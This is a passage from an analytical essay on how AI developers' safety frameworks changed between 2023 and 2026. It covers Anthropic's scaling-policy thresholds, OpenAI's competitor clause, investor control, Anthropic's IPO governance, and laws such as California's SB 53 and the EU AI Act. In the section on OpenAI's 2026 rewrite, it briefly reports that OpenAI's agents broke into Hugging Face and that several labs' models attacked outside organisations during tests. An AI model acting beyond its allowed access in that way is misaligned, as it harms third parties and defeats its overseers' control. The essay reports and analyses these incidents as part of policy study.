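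Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* give some support to that hope. In February the company set a goal of being able, by January 2027, to find weaknesses in its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. It had only moderate confidence that it would succeed, but reported completing the goal on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early. This is a real achievement if Anthropic's own comparison with the outsiders is sound. But the goal required engineers to build something, and a company can want better safeguards without intending to delay a model.

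Critics' strongest objection was that the rewrite made Anthropic's promises harder to trust. Staff had described the earlier policy as binding the company "to the mast", like Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him up so that he couldn't follow the Sirens' song. A commitment of that kind is meant to hold even when the company wants to abandon it. Anyone who joined, funded or praised Anthropic because of the promise had expected it to hold especially under competitive pressure. If strong competition is a good enough reason to drop the promise, it never protected people in the situation where they most needed it.

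In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, listed reasons for doubting Anthropic's intentions, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz set out in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. One was that Anthropic's rewrite had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei, the company's chief executive, responded with a list that included supporting California's AI safety law, filtering biology questions aggressively and delaying a model called Mythos. Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic had given up a lot by making these choices, but suspected that in several cases it had had little option. Even if every item on Amodei's list counts in Anthropic's favour, choices the company made freely don't address Calvin's concern about whether it would slow down or stop when it didn't want to.

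Anthropic's defenders can reply that the policy was never binding. The company published it as a document that it would keep revising, and its board could always change it. This is true of the text and is the best answer to the charge that Anthropic broke a contract, but it is a weaker answer to people who relied on what staff told them about the policy.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei had explained neither why he thought Anthropic could build it safely nor how he would discover that he was wrong. The 2023 promise, despite its exceptions, was supposed to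 answer the second question in advance by naming tests whose results would make the company stop.

Amodei also argued that Anthropic improves its rivals' conduct by example, which he called a race to the top. When new recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he wrote, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is hard to square with the case for the rewrite, which relies on the premise that rivals would carry on if Anthropic held back. The two can both be true if rivals copy practices that require little sacrifice and ignore those that require a lot, since a pause requires about as much sacrifice as a safety practice can. In that case, setting an example won't reliably spread the protections that require the most sacrifice, and only a rule that applies to every developer will secure them.

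The collective-action argument is a better reason for an exception to the duty to hold back than for removing that duty. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which holding back would let careless rivals lead the field, had "not yet arisen". It already had a footnote for that situation, and could have clarified the footnote while keeping the duty in all other cases. Instead, it removed the general duty before the exception was needed. Anthropic's doubts about the science of testing are a better reason for a general rewrite, because an exception for rivals would not have resolved them. Those doubts explain why the company stopped naming specific protections years ahead, but not why a close race should release it from the duty to delay.

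### A threshold that kept changing

The two remaining promises to delay depend on Anthropic's threshold for considering a model highly capable, which it redefined twice within five months of the rewrite. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the threshold was met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI doubled the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities compared with what Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to research.

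A doubled rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a developer normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods each year, so its effective scale grows 9-fold (3 × 3). At a doubled rate, it would grow about 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year. Achieving this would take a good deal more than doubling each researcher's output, since twice the effort doesn't always produce twice the progress.

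In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) added a requirement that the rate also be double the fastest Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. The trend must now seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration, whereas the April version required only that it could.

The change matters if progress would otherwise be slowing down. Suppose human researchers once achieved ninefold growth a year but, with the easy discoveries gone, would now achieve only threefold growth by themselves. With AI's help, they are back to ninefold. That equals two years of growth at the slower rate (3 × 3 = 9), so AI has doubled the rate of progress, and a model could have met the April threshold. It does not meet the July threshold, which would require 81-fold growth (9 × 9). Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect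 AI systems improving AI at an ever faster pace, and in this example progress is only holding steady. That purpose is coherent, but the company would depend on AI for a large share of its research, and neither promise to delay would apply.

The timing was again close, as Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered the models the company had on 15 July, a week after the new wording took effect. Anthropic estimated that progress had accelerated by a factor of less than two. It gave METR a private version of the report and other unpublished data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The threshold was easier to meet under the April wording, so the case that the models had crossed it would have been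 at least as strong.

In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article co-credited to a bot, Zinner (2026) puts METR's estimate from the private figures at 1.97, almost exactly a doubling. He also reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the line in July. The disagreement was therefore over a very small margin, which supports Anthropic's view that precise thresholds are hard to use. A small change of wording can also matter a lot when a company is this close to a threshold.

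Anthropic then decided that it had met the threshold after all. Zinner quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which the company told US securities regulators that it had based this conclusion on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. Its shares began trading nine days later, in an offering that raised $81 billion according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website. A developer preparing to sell shares has a legal reason to disclose such a risk, so Anthropic may have made the disclosure as much because of securities law as because of its safety policy.

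Under the 2023 policy, reaching a threshold without the matching protections was a reason to stop. In November, Anthropic wrote that it was "evaluating the implications". The current policy's plans for such a moment are the security and monitoring projects on the company's list, and it requires a delay only if one of the two situations involving competitors applies. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, had promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay in training the next model. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that he described it as a proactive step to meet a higher standard of safety. The delay suggests that Anthropic will hold back without a written duty, but it doesn't show how long the company would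 do so if a rival took the lead.

Anthropic revised its highest biological threshold in a similar way in May 2026. The February wording covered models that could significantly help well-supported teams create weapons with effects far beyond those of COVID-19. The new wording is stricter in that it covers weapons with effects comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19, but it also requires that the model be able to stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit. A model that significantly helped a team without replacing the specialist could have met the old wording but would not meet the new one. Anthropic said the revised threshold better matched the danger that concerned it.

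Other changes made the policy stricter. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. From July the company had to disclose in general terms when it removed material from a public report. But in the same July revision it stopped promising complete reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. At least 200 employees would receive them, and the rest would see versions with a few sensitive passages removed. The revisions since February have given outsiders more ways to check Anthropic's reasoning, but they have also made the conditions that would force it to delay harder to meet.

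### OpenAI's conditional exception

OpenAI's first framework, the beta version of December 2023, rated each model from Low to Critical on cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after protections was Medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that rating was High or below. OpenAI would have had to stop developing a model that stayed at Critical in persuasion, for example.

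In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the tracked areas to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. To be tracked, a danger now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new in kind or degree, and either sudden or impossible to reverse. OpenAI judged that persuasion did not meet these criteria. One argument for removing it is that political manipulation usually works slowly and through many channels, so testing a single model may reveal little about it. But from then on, no persuasion score, however high, was grounds for holding back a model under the framework.

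The same revision introduced OpenAI's competitor clause. If another frontier developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical abilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

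These conditions make the clause considerably narrower than Anthropic's 2026 appendix. OpenAI's ordinary requirements apply until it has established a particular fact about a particular competitor, and suspecting that one may soon act recklessly is not enough. The public announcement would also give critics a dated decision to examine. The requirement to remain safer than the rival is weaker, because a rival with no safeguards sets a very low standard. Most of the restraint therefore comes from OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk. If several developers had clauses like this, each might lower its protections in response to the last, and each could still say it was slightly safer than another developer.

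OpenAI published the revision on 15 April 2025 and released o3, then its most capable reasoning model, the next day. It may have changed the rules to make the release easier, or it may have wanted the new rules in place before an important launch. Like Anthropic, OpenAI wrote its competitor clause for a situation that might arise later, and did not claim that it already needed the exception.

OpenAI's rewrite, announced on 18 August 2026, went in the other direction. It came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. KTVU lists the break-in among several cases in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta attacked outside organisations during tests. OpenAI's framework had concentrated on what a customer might do with a released model, but this harm came from a model still inside the company, so no rule about release dates could have prevented it.

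The break-in was only one reason for the rewrite. Astra's test results had arrived in the same few weeks, and OpenAI would have had to write detailed security controls for the Critical level even if its agents had never left their test. The break-in better explains why OpenAI now requires a safety review before it uses a model internally. As of early December 2026, it was unconfirmed whether OpenAI had published a complete replacement for the 2025 framework, so it was also unclear whether the competitor clause would survive.

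### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 contains a reservation much like the one Anthropic adopted a year later. It presents its security levels as recommendations to the whole industry, on the reasoning that one company's security does little for society if another company fails to protect an equally dangerous model. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large internal uses of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. It also added a threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Five months earlier, OpenAI had decided that persuasion, a very similar risk, didn't belong in a framework for severe risks. Google DeepMind's decision may not have been an independent scientific judgement, because the EU's code of practice, published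 in July 2025, had named harmful manipulation as a risk for developers to assess.

Meta built the comparison with others into its thresholds. Under its February 2025 framework, the company stops development if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome and it cannot reduce the risk enough. The word "uniquely" functions partly as a competitor clause. Once a rival's public model can give the same help, Meta's model no longer enables the outcome uniquely, and the company can go ahead without invoking an exception or announcing a change. OpenAI avoids this problem in biology by using a fixed 2021 baseline.

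xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and replaced it that August with one that relied on its own models' test scores. For example, it aimed for its models to answer fewer than one in 20 dangerous requests on its test, and to lie in fewer than half the cases on a public test of honesty. Scores like these don't depend on competitors, and an outsider with access to the model can try to reproduce them. But they measure how a model behaves when asked and reveal little about how dangerous it would be if someone removed its safeguards. A developer could meet them without ever having to decide whether a model was too capable to release.

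### The revisions compared

The last column of the table lists circumstances present when each change was made. They may not have caused it.

| Date | Change | Reason given | Other pressures at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic drops prespecified tests, allows six months between evaluations and widens its exception for reckless rivals | Tests were changing quickly and rushed ones were less reliable | A review had found small breaches of the first policy |
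| March 2025 | Anthropic adds a threshold for state weapons programmes and stops promising to define the next level's tests early | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels | Anthropic had raised $3.5 billion that month |
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds a competitor clause and stops tracking persuasion | A rival could raise the world's level of risk, and persuasion did not meet the new criteria | The o3 model launched the next day, and OpenAI had just announced a $40 billion funding round |
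| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes more insiders from its ASL-3 security standard | Theft by insiders added little to the main danger | Its first ASL-3 model was eight days from release |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and reviews of some internal uses | Its understanding of severe risks had developed | The EU's code of practice had named manipulation as a risk |
| February 2026 | Anthropic replaces its general duty to pause with company plans, industry recommendations and two conditional duties to delay | Pausing alone could leave the field to careless rivals, and fixed lists of controls were too rigid | Its research threshold was hard to rule out, it had just raised $30 billion, and it was in dispute with the Pentagon |
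| April 2026 | Anthropic redefines the research threshold, states that it may still pause, and strengthens the trust's role in outside reviews | Readers had found parts of the February text unclear | Critics were attacking the weaker promise |
| May 2026 | Anthropic revises its highest biological threshold | The new wording better matched the danger | More capable models were approaching release |
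| July 2026 | Anthropic makes the research threshold harder to meet and limits access to complete Risk Reports | Steady progress is not runaway acceleration, and some information was too sensitive to share widely | METR later thought it plausible that models from the following week had crossed the threshold |
| August 2026 | OpenAI announces a rewrite of its framework | It needed stricter safeguards for more capable models | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible Critical rating |

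## How much say do investors have over safety?

Anthropic and OpenAI made several of their largest policy revisions within weeks of announcing billions of dollars in new funding. The timing is weak evidence of investor pressure, because both companies have raised money so often that almost any revision would fall near a funding round. It is more useful to ask how an investor could change a safety target, and then look for cases where one did.

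Investors can have formal control through votes, board seats and directors' legal duties to them. They can also provide or withhold capital that the developer will need later. If the company is publicly traded, they can sell their shares, which lowers the price and reduces the wealth of the people who decide about safety. The need for capital and the share price can affect safety decisions even if investors never mention safety. Managers may weaken a target because they expect investors to dislike it, and this influence leaves few records.

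Formal control is the easiest form of investor influence to study, at least at Anthropic. On 26 October 2026 the company published its prospectus, a document for potential shareholders that describes its business, its risks and who controls it. Its shares began trading on 19 November.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate ownership from control. The public can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class A holders together have 49.9% of the votes on general shareholder matters, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains, and a single Class F share carries the other 50.1%. That share belongs to Founder LLC, a company made up of Anthropic's seven co-founders. A majority of the seven decides how to vote it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so four founders who agree can outvote all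 other shareholders combined. The founders keep this power until about three years after the number of them still at the company falls below three, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

Google and Amazon have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and also rent it computing power. Their Class N shares carry no ordinary votes, as Mowshowitz notes in his reading of the prospectus. Any influence they have over safety must therefore come from the money or computing power they provide.

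Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Its five trustees have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic writes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it tried to insulate them from any financial interest in its success. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the trust chooses four of the seven directors and the founders effectively choose the other three.

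The trust may have less control over the fourth seat. Mowshowitz calls one seat trickier than the rest. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust nominates this director but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove them. The article is a rewritten wire story, which makes it a weak source. Nasdaq's rules let Anthropic put insiders on that committee, and The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, will sit on it. If the wire story is right, the trust has three secure seats and shares control of the deciding one with the founders.

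The rules for ending the trust have changed in the founders' favour. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's designers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, said that a supermajority of stockholders, growing larger over time, would check the trustees. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders opposed. Since the listing, dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR, so outside investors can no longer end the trust by themselves and any one founder can block its dissolution. In this respect, going public reduced investors' formal power over safety.

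Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain how this differs from an ordinary corporation. He said Musk's offer was so far above the company's value that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered that concern.

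Delaware courts will generally accept how these directors balanced the interests if they were informed, had no personal conflict and did not make a decision that no sensible person would approve. In a listed company, only shareholders who own at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if that is less, can sue over the balance. The people a dangerous model might harm can't use the duty to balance these interests to demand a delay. The law protects directors who choose safety over profit, but it protects them almost as much if they do the opposite.

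### Who could decide a two-month delay?

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that would sell well, and its safety staff want two more months of tests. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would normally decide whether to wait. If they did, public shareholders would have no vote and would probably lose if they sued. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic has also warned them it may delay or abandon opportunities at the expense of near-term shareholder value.

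If the two executives chose to release the model, the trust could not order a delay or dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. It would have to persuade the directors it elected, or replace them with people who favoured waiting. Four of the seven directors could then instruct Amodei to wait or, as boards ordinarily can, replace him. The disputed seventh seat might therefore decide whether the release was delayed. The founders could try to dissolve the trust in response, but a single founder who sided with the safety staff would stop them.

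Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, described a very similar case to NPR in November 2026. He warned that in a fight over whether to hold a model back for a couple of months, founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". Mowshowitz also concluded that founders and employees could overrule the trust together. Employees get Class E shares, which have no economic value but carry votes on limited matters. The number of shares they get depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity.

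Before ringing the opening bell at Nasdaq, Amodei said that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe, and "will not bend to either business nor political pressure". He added that the money from the listing strengthened its resolve. His answer described what the founders want now, but did not address Tallarita's question of what would happen if they stopped wanting to wait.

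A stronger defence of the power to dissolve the trust comes from research by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School on companies whose "mission guardians" can overrule investors. Fried argues that guardians who can be removed will avoid provoking a fight like the one at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, and so keep some influence. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes this case, which is the researchers' main example. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors whom it could not easily remove. In 2021 the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever overrode them and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream, the outcome they had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its whole ice cream business.

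His argument concerned the older rule, under which investors could end the trust. The founders now hold that power too, so the trustees have most reason to back down in disputes where all seven founders agree with one another, which is also when an independent check would be most useful. Fried regarded Anthropic's arrangement as untested. Gadinis said agreement between the trust and the founders helped Anthropic delay the general release of its Mythos model, but he noted, according to NPR, that the company felt it was leading the field at the time. Because the trust and the founders agreed, the delay is no evidence of what the trust could do against the founders' wishes.

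### The need for more money

A developer that needs investors' money to build its next model has to care what they think, however many votes they have. Anthropic is not currently in that position. According to Mowshowitz, it had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June 2026 and still had $131.7 billion of it in cash and short-term investments. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts the proceeds of the November listing and a related private share sale at more than $107 billion.

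But Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than that on computing. The Los Angeles Times counted roughly $500 billion in deals that the company can't cancel. Of this, SpaceX's AI business, which competes with Anthropic, is due up to $120.5 billion. Google is due $114.5 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. Mowshowitz put the total commitments at about $800 billion. Estimates vary with the contracts and options they include, but to meet either total Anthropic will need years of rapid growth, new capital or both.

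The SpaceX agreement gives an idea of the pressure. Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity was available. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company expected full capacity in December 2026. The payments would then come to about $37 billion a year, slightly more than the company's revenue of $35 billion in the 12 months to September. Revenue was growing so fast that this comparison will soon be out of date, but it shows how much the company has staked on continued growth.

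A company with these contracts can afford a short delay much more easily than a long pause. Anthropic earned about $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. If a new model would have increased sales by a fifth, holding it back for two months would cost around $2.2 billion, less than 2% of the money the company had in June. A pause long enough to end its growth would leave it with enormous bills for capacity without customers to use it. Managers therefore have good reason to write safety targets that allow short delays and avoid open-ended ones.

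Anthropic's current policy fits that pattern, but the contracts can't simply have caused it, because they came later. The company removed its general duty to pause in February 2026, then reached the Amazon agreement in April and those with SpaceX from May onwards. Its managers may have known in February that they would need deals on this scale. No published document shows that an investor or supplier asked for the change, so it is an inference that future capital influenced it.

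### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic warned investors about the dangers of its technology in its IPO prospectus, nearly a third of which covers risks. It said that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, that new models might develop too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them, and that insurers might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophe, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

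The warnings are poor evidence of how much the company would sacrifice for safety. The securities lawyer John Coffee points out in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* that disclosing a risk helps protect a company if investors later accuse it of fraud. Investors learned less about what safety costs. In the draft that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive", admitted that the returns were unclear, and said it had to compete with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds. The draft gave no figure, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Earlier that month, Anthropic had told the public that safety work took about 6% of the computing power used for its AI research during a sample week in July.

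Anthropic also described slowing down differently to each audience. At Nasdaq, Amodei promised without qualification to take as long as necessary. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it would bring in embedded evaluators on its own but would slow development only if the whole industry did. He concluded that the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The statements are compatible if Amodei meant that Anthropic would delay a particular unsafe model and the prospectus was about the general speed of research. But a listener at Nasdaq could easily have thought he was promising more than the prospectus did.

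Anthropic also described to investors a culture in which capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing". The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* reports the company's argument that AI must become much more capable to become safer. This is partly true, because researchers need advanced models to study their dangers and build defences. But it gives investors little idea of whether Anthropic would prioritise capability or safety when a safety test delays a release.

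There is also only indirect evidence of how much Anthropic's revenue depends on frequent releases. Many customers can stop paying at any time, and Mowshowitz linked slower growth in the third quarter partly to models that users liked less than OpenAI's Astra. He says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. If so, a safety target that slowed research would worry its investors more than one that held back a finished model for a few weeks.

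### The share price

Public shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders, but they can push the share price down by selling. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 5% fall would cost shareholders $75 billion, more than 30 times the $2.2 billion in sales lost to the imagined delay. Each founder owns a stake worth more than $20 billion and would lose over $1 billion. Employees hold an estimated $232 billion in equity, and those who aren't founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading.

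Tallarita told NPR that if safety decisions hurt profits, the share price would react and investors would have reason to pressure the company. Pressure might also come from inside the company. A researcher who has planned a house purchase around the share price may find it harder to recommend another month of tests. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which gives them less personal reason to want a high price, but a lower price would still mean less money for the causes they support.

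A share price can also fall because a company was careless. If investors expected a rushed release to end in lawsuits or a ban, they might welcome a delay. But some of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people other than the company's owners, and shareholders who plan to sell within a year have little reason to worry about a remote one.

Anthropic's listing is a first, imperfect test of how investors respond to caution. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's public benefit status could make some investors value the stock less. When Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, some observers speculated that the banks arranging the sale might have to cut the price or postpone it. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78, and they finished the first day 17% higher. The company was worth about $1.5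 trillion at the offering price, less than the $2 trillion mentioned in earlier reports, but technology shares in general had been falling since early October.

Investors may have paid that price because they accepted that Anthropic would sometimes put safety first, or because they didn't believe it would; the result is consistent with either explanation. Eleven days after the listing, Anthropic delayed a training run. So far there is no documented case of its share price changing one of its safety targets.

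### OpenAI before and after its recapitalisation

OpenAI is the clearest case of investors helping to defeat directors who had complete formal control. In November 2023 its non-profit board, which had no duty to make money for investors, dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees with valuable shares campaigned for his return, and that the company reinstated him five days later. Nearly all of its 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft. Two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned.

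Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but it could offer the staff jobs and computing power, and that was enough to make the board's decision to dismiss Sam Altman unworkable. Investors helped reverse a decision about who ran the company, but any effect on particular safety targets is an inference. Press reports gave safety concerns as part of the reason for the dismissal, while the board's public explanation was that Altman had not been consistently candid.

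There is more direct evidence about the Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI and Microsoft ran together. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. Microsoft, an OpenAI investor, had bypassed a safety procedure it helped create. But it did so as a company with its own product to launch, and the test doesn't show that it pressured OpenAI.

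OpenAI's need for capital also changed its structure. Under a 2025 funding agreement, SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, could have cut a $40 billion round to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI recapitalised that October, becoming a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the company and the power to appoint every director. Microsoft held about 27%. OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, but Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on new computing contracts, making it easier for OpenAI to find other suppliers.

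The attorneys general of Delaware and California had to be satisfied that the change protected the charity's mission, and they obtained conditions on safety. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and can stop a release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board but may observe its meetings.

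Under these terms, the committee could delay a profitable OpenAI model by two months, and directors could not object that it would reduce revenue. Anthropic's directors are allowed to consider lost revenue, and no committee outside its board can order a delay. On paper, OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty than Anthropic's because state officials demanded it.

Gioino reports Fried's doubts about how it will work. Nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board, and Fried argued that Altman chose the current members. Fried didn't expect them to do anything reckless in the near term, but he believed the structure constrained future directors no more than the old one had in 2023. He also thought OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to relax the agreement if its terms made a stock market listing difficult. Altman has since postponed the listing, saying the safety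 problems of 2026 made it a bad time to go public. OpenAI had already indicated it was unlikely to be ready that year, so safety may not have been the main reason.

In Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its charitable origins, former board members testified that Altman had misled them. A jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026, but the verdict did not settle whether investors had influenced safety decisions. If the board members' testimony is accurate, OpenAI's directors had the power to enforce safety targets but lacked reliable information about whether the company was meeting them. The Foundation's committee will depend on the same management for much of its information.

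### Google DeepMind and Meta

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta went public long before anyone wrote an AI safety framework, and neither is a public benefit corporation. Both earn most of their money from advertising, so they don't need new investors to pay for each model, and delaying a model would affect their share price less than it would Anthropic's. The founders of both companies hold special shares that give them a majority of the votes.

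DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a legal structure that would make the lab more independent of Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks that year without granting it. DeepMind therefore has no separate body with the formal power to insist on a delay that Alphabet's management opposes. There is no documentation of how often Alphabet has used its control to change a DeepMind safety target.

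For years, Meta resisted activist investors who tried to raise the issue of child protection at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over it, The Straits Times reports. Mark Zuckerberg's votes had allowed the company to ignore these investors. Anthropic's founders could use their Class F share to do the same, whether investors want faster releases or think the company has become careless.

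## Do laws raise safety targets or record existing ones?

Investors have to persuade the people who control a company to change a safety target, while a government can order the change. The main American laws on frontier AI don't do so. They require a developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework, so the company still decides how capable a model must be before it needs stronger protections. Such a law could make a nominal target binding without making it more demanding. It could also give the company's lawyers a reason to weaken the target.

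### Who sets the level?

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must address, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, protection of unreleased weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must describe its approach to each subject, but the law itself sets no capability threshold or safeguard, so two companies could choose very different thresholds for the same danger and both comply.

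A large developer must follow the framework it publishes. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is doing so, but the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes.

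The European Union gives its regulator more influence over the level of safety developers aim for. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and they can show compliance by following the Code of Practice, published in July 2025. A developer that signs the Code's safety and security chapter must write a framework covering at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. The developer proposes its own risk tiers and test for acceptable risk, but it must send the framework and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office, which can question what they contain.

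Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand safeguards, take a model off the EU market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with revenue of $35 billion, as Anthropic had in the year to September, the maximum fine is about $1 billion, roughly a thousand times California's maximum for one violation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's whole code of practice. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

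New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach closely. Large developers must publish and follow their own framework, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

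Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits, which California does not require. An auditor can find a skipped test that a regulator reading published documents would miss. But an auditor who only checks whether a company follows its own framework has no reason to object if the framework requires too little.

Legislators in California and New York had first tried to set their own limit on risk. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes SB 53 as the successor to SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever their own policies allowed. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign only after legislators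 accepted a text closer to SB 53.

California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry practice, but added that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough. Like the car makers Meyer and Rowan describe, the developers had helped to shape the rules they would have to follow.

### The incentive to promise less

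A law that punishes a company for breaking its own promises makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. Anthropic missed an evaluation deadline by three days under its first policy. If its California framework contained the same deadline, a similar delay could now count as a violation. A developer that had promised to test its models "regularly" would not have broken its promise, even if it tested them less often than Anthropic did.

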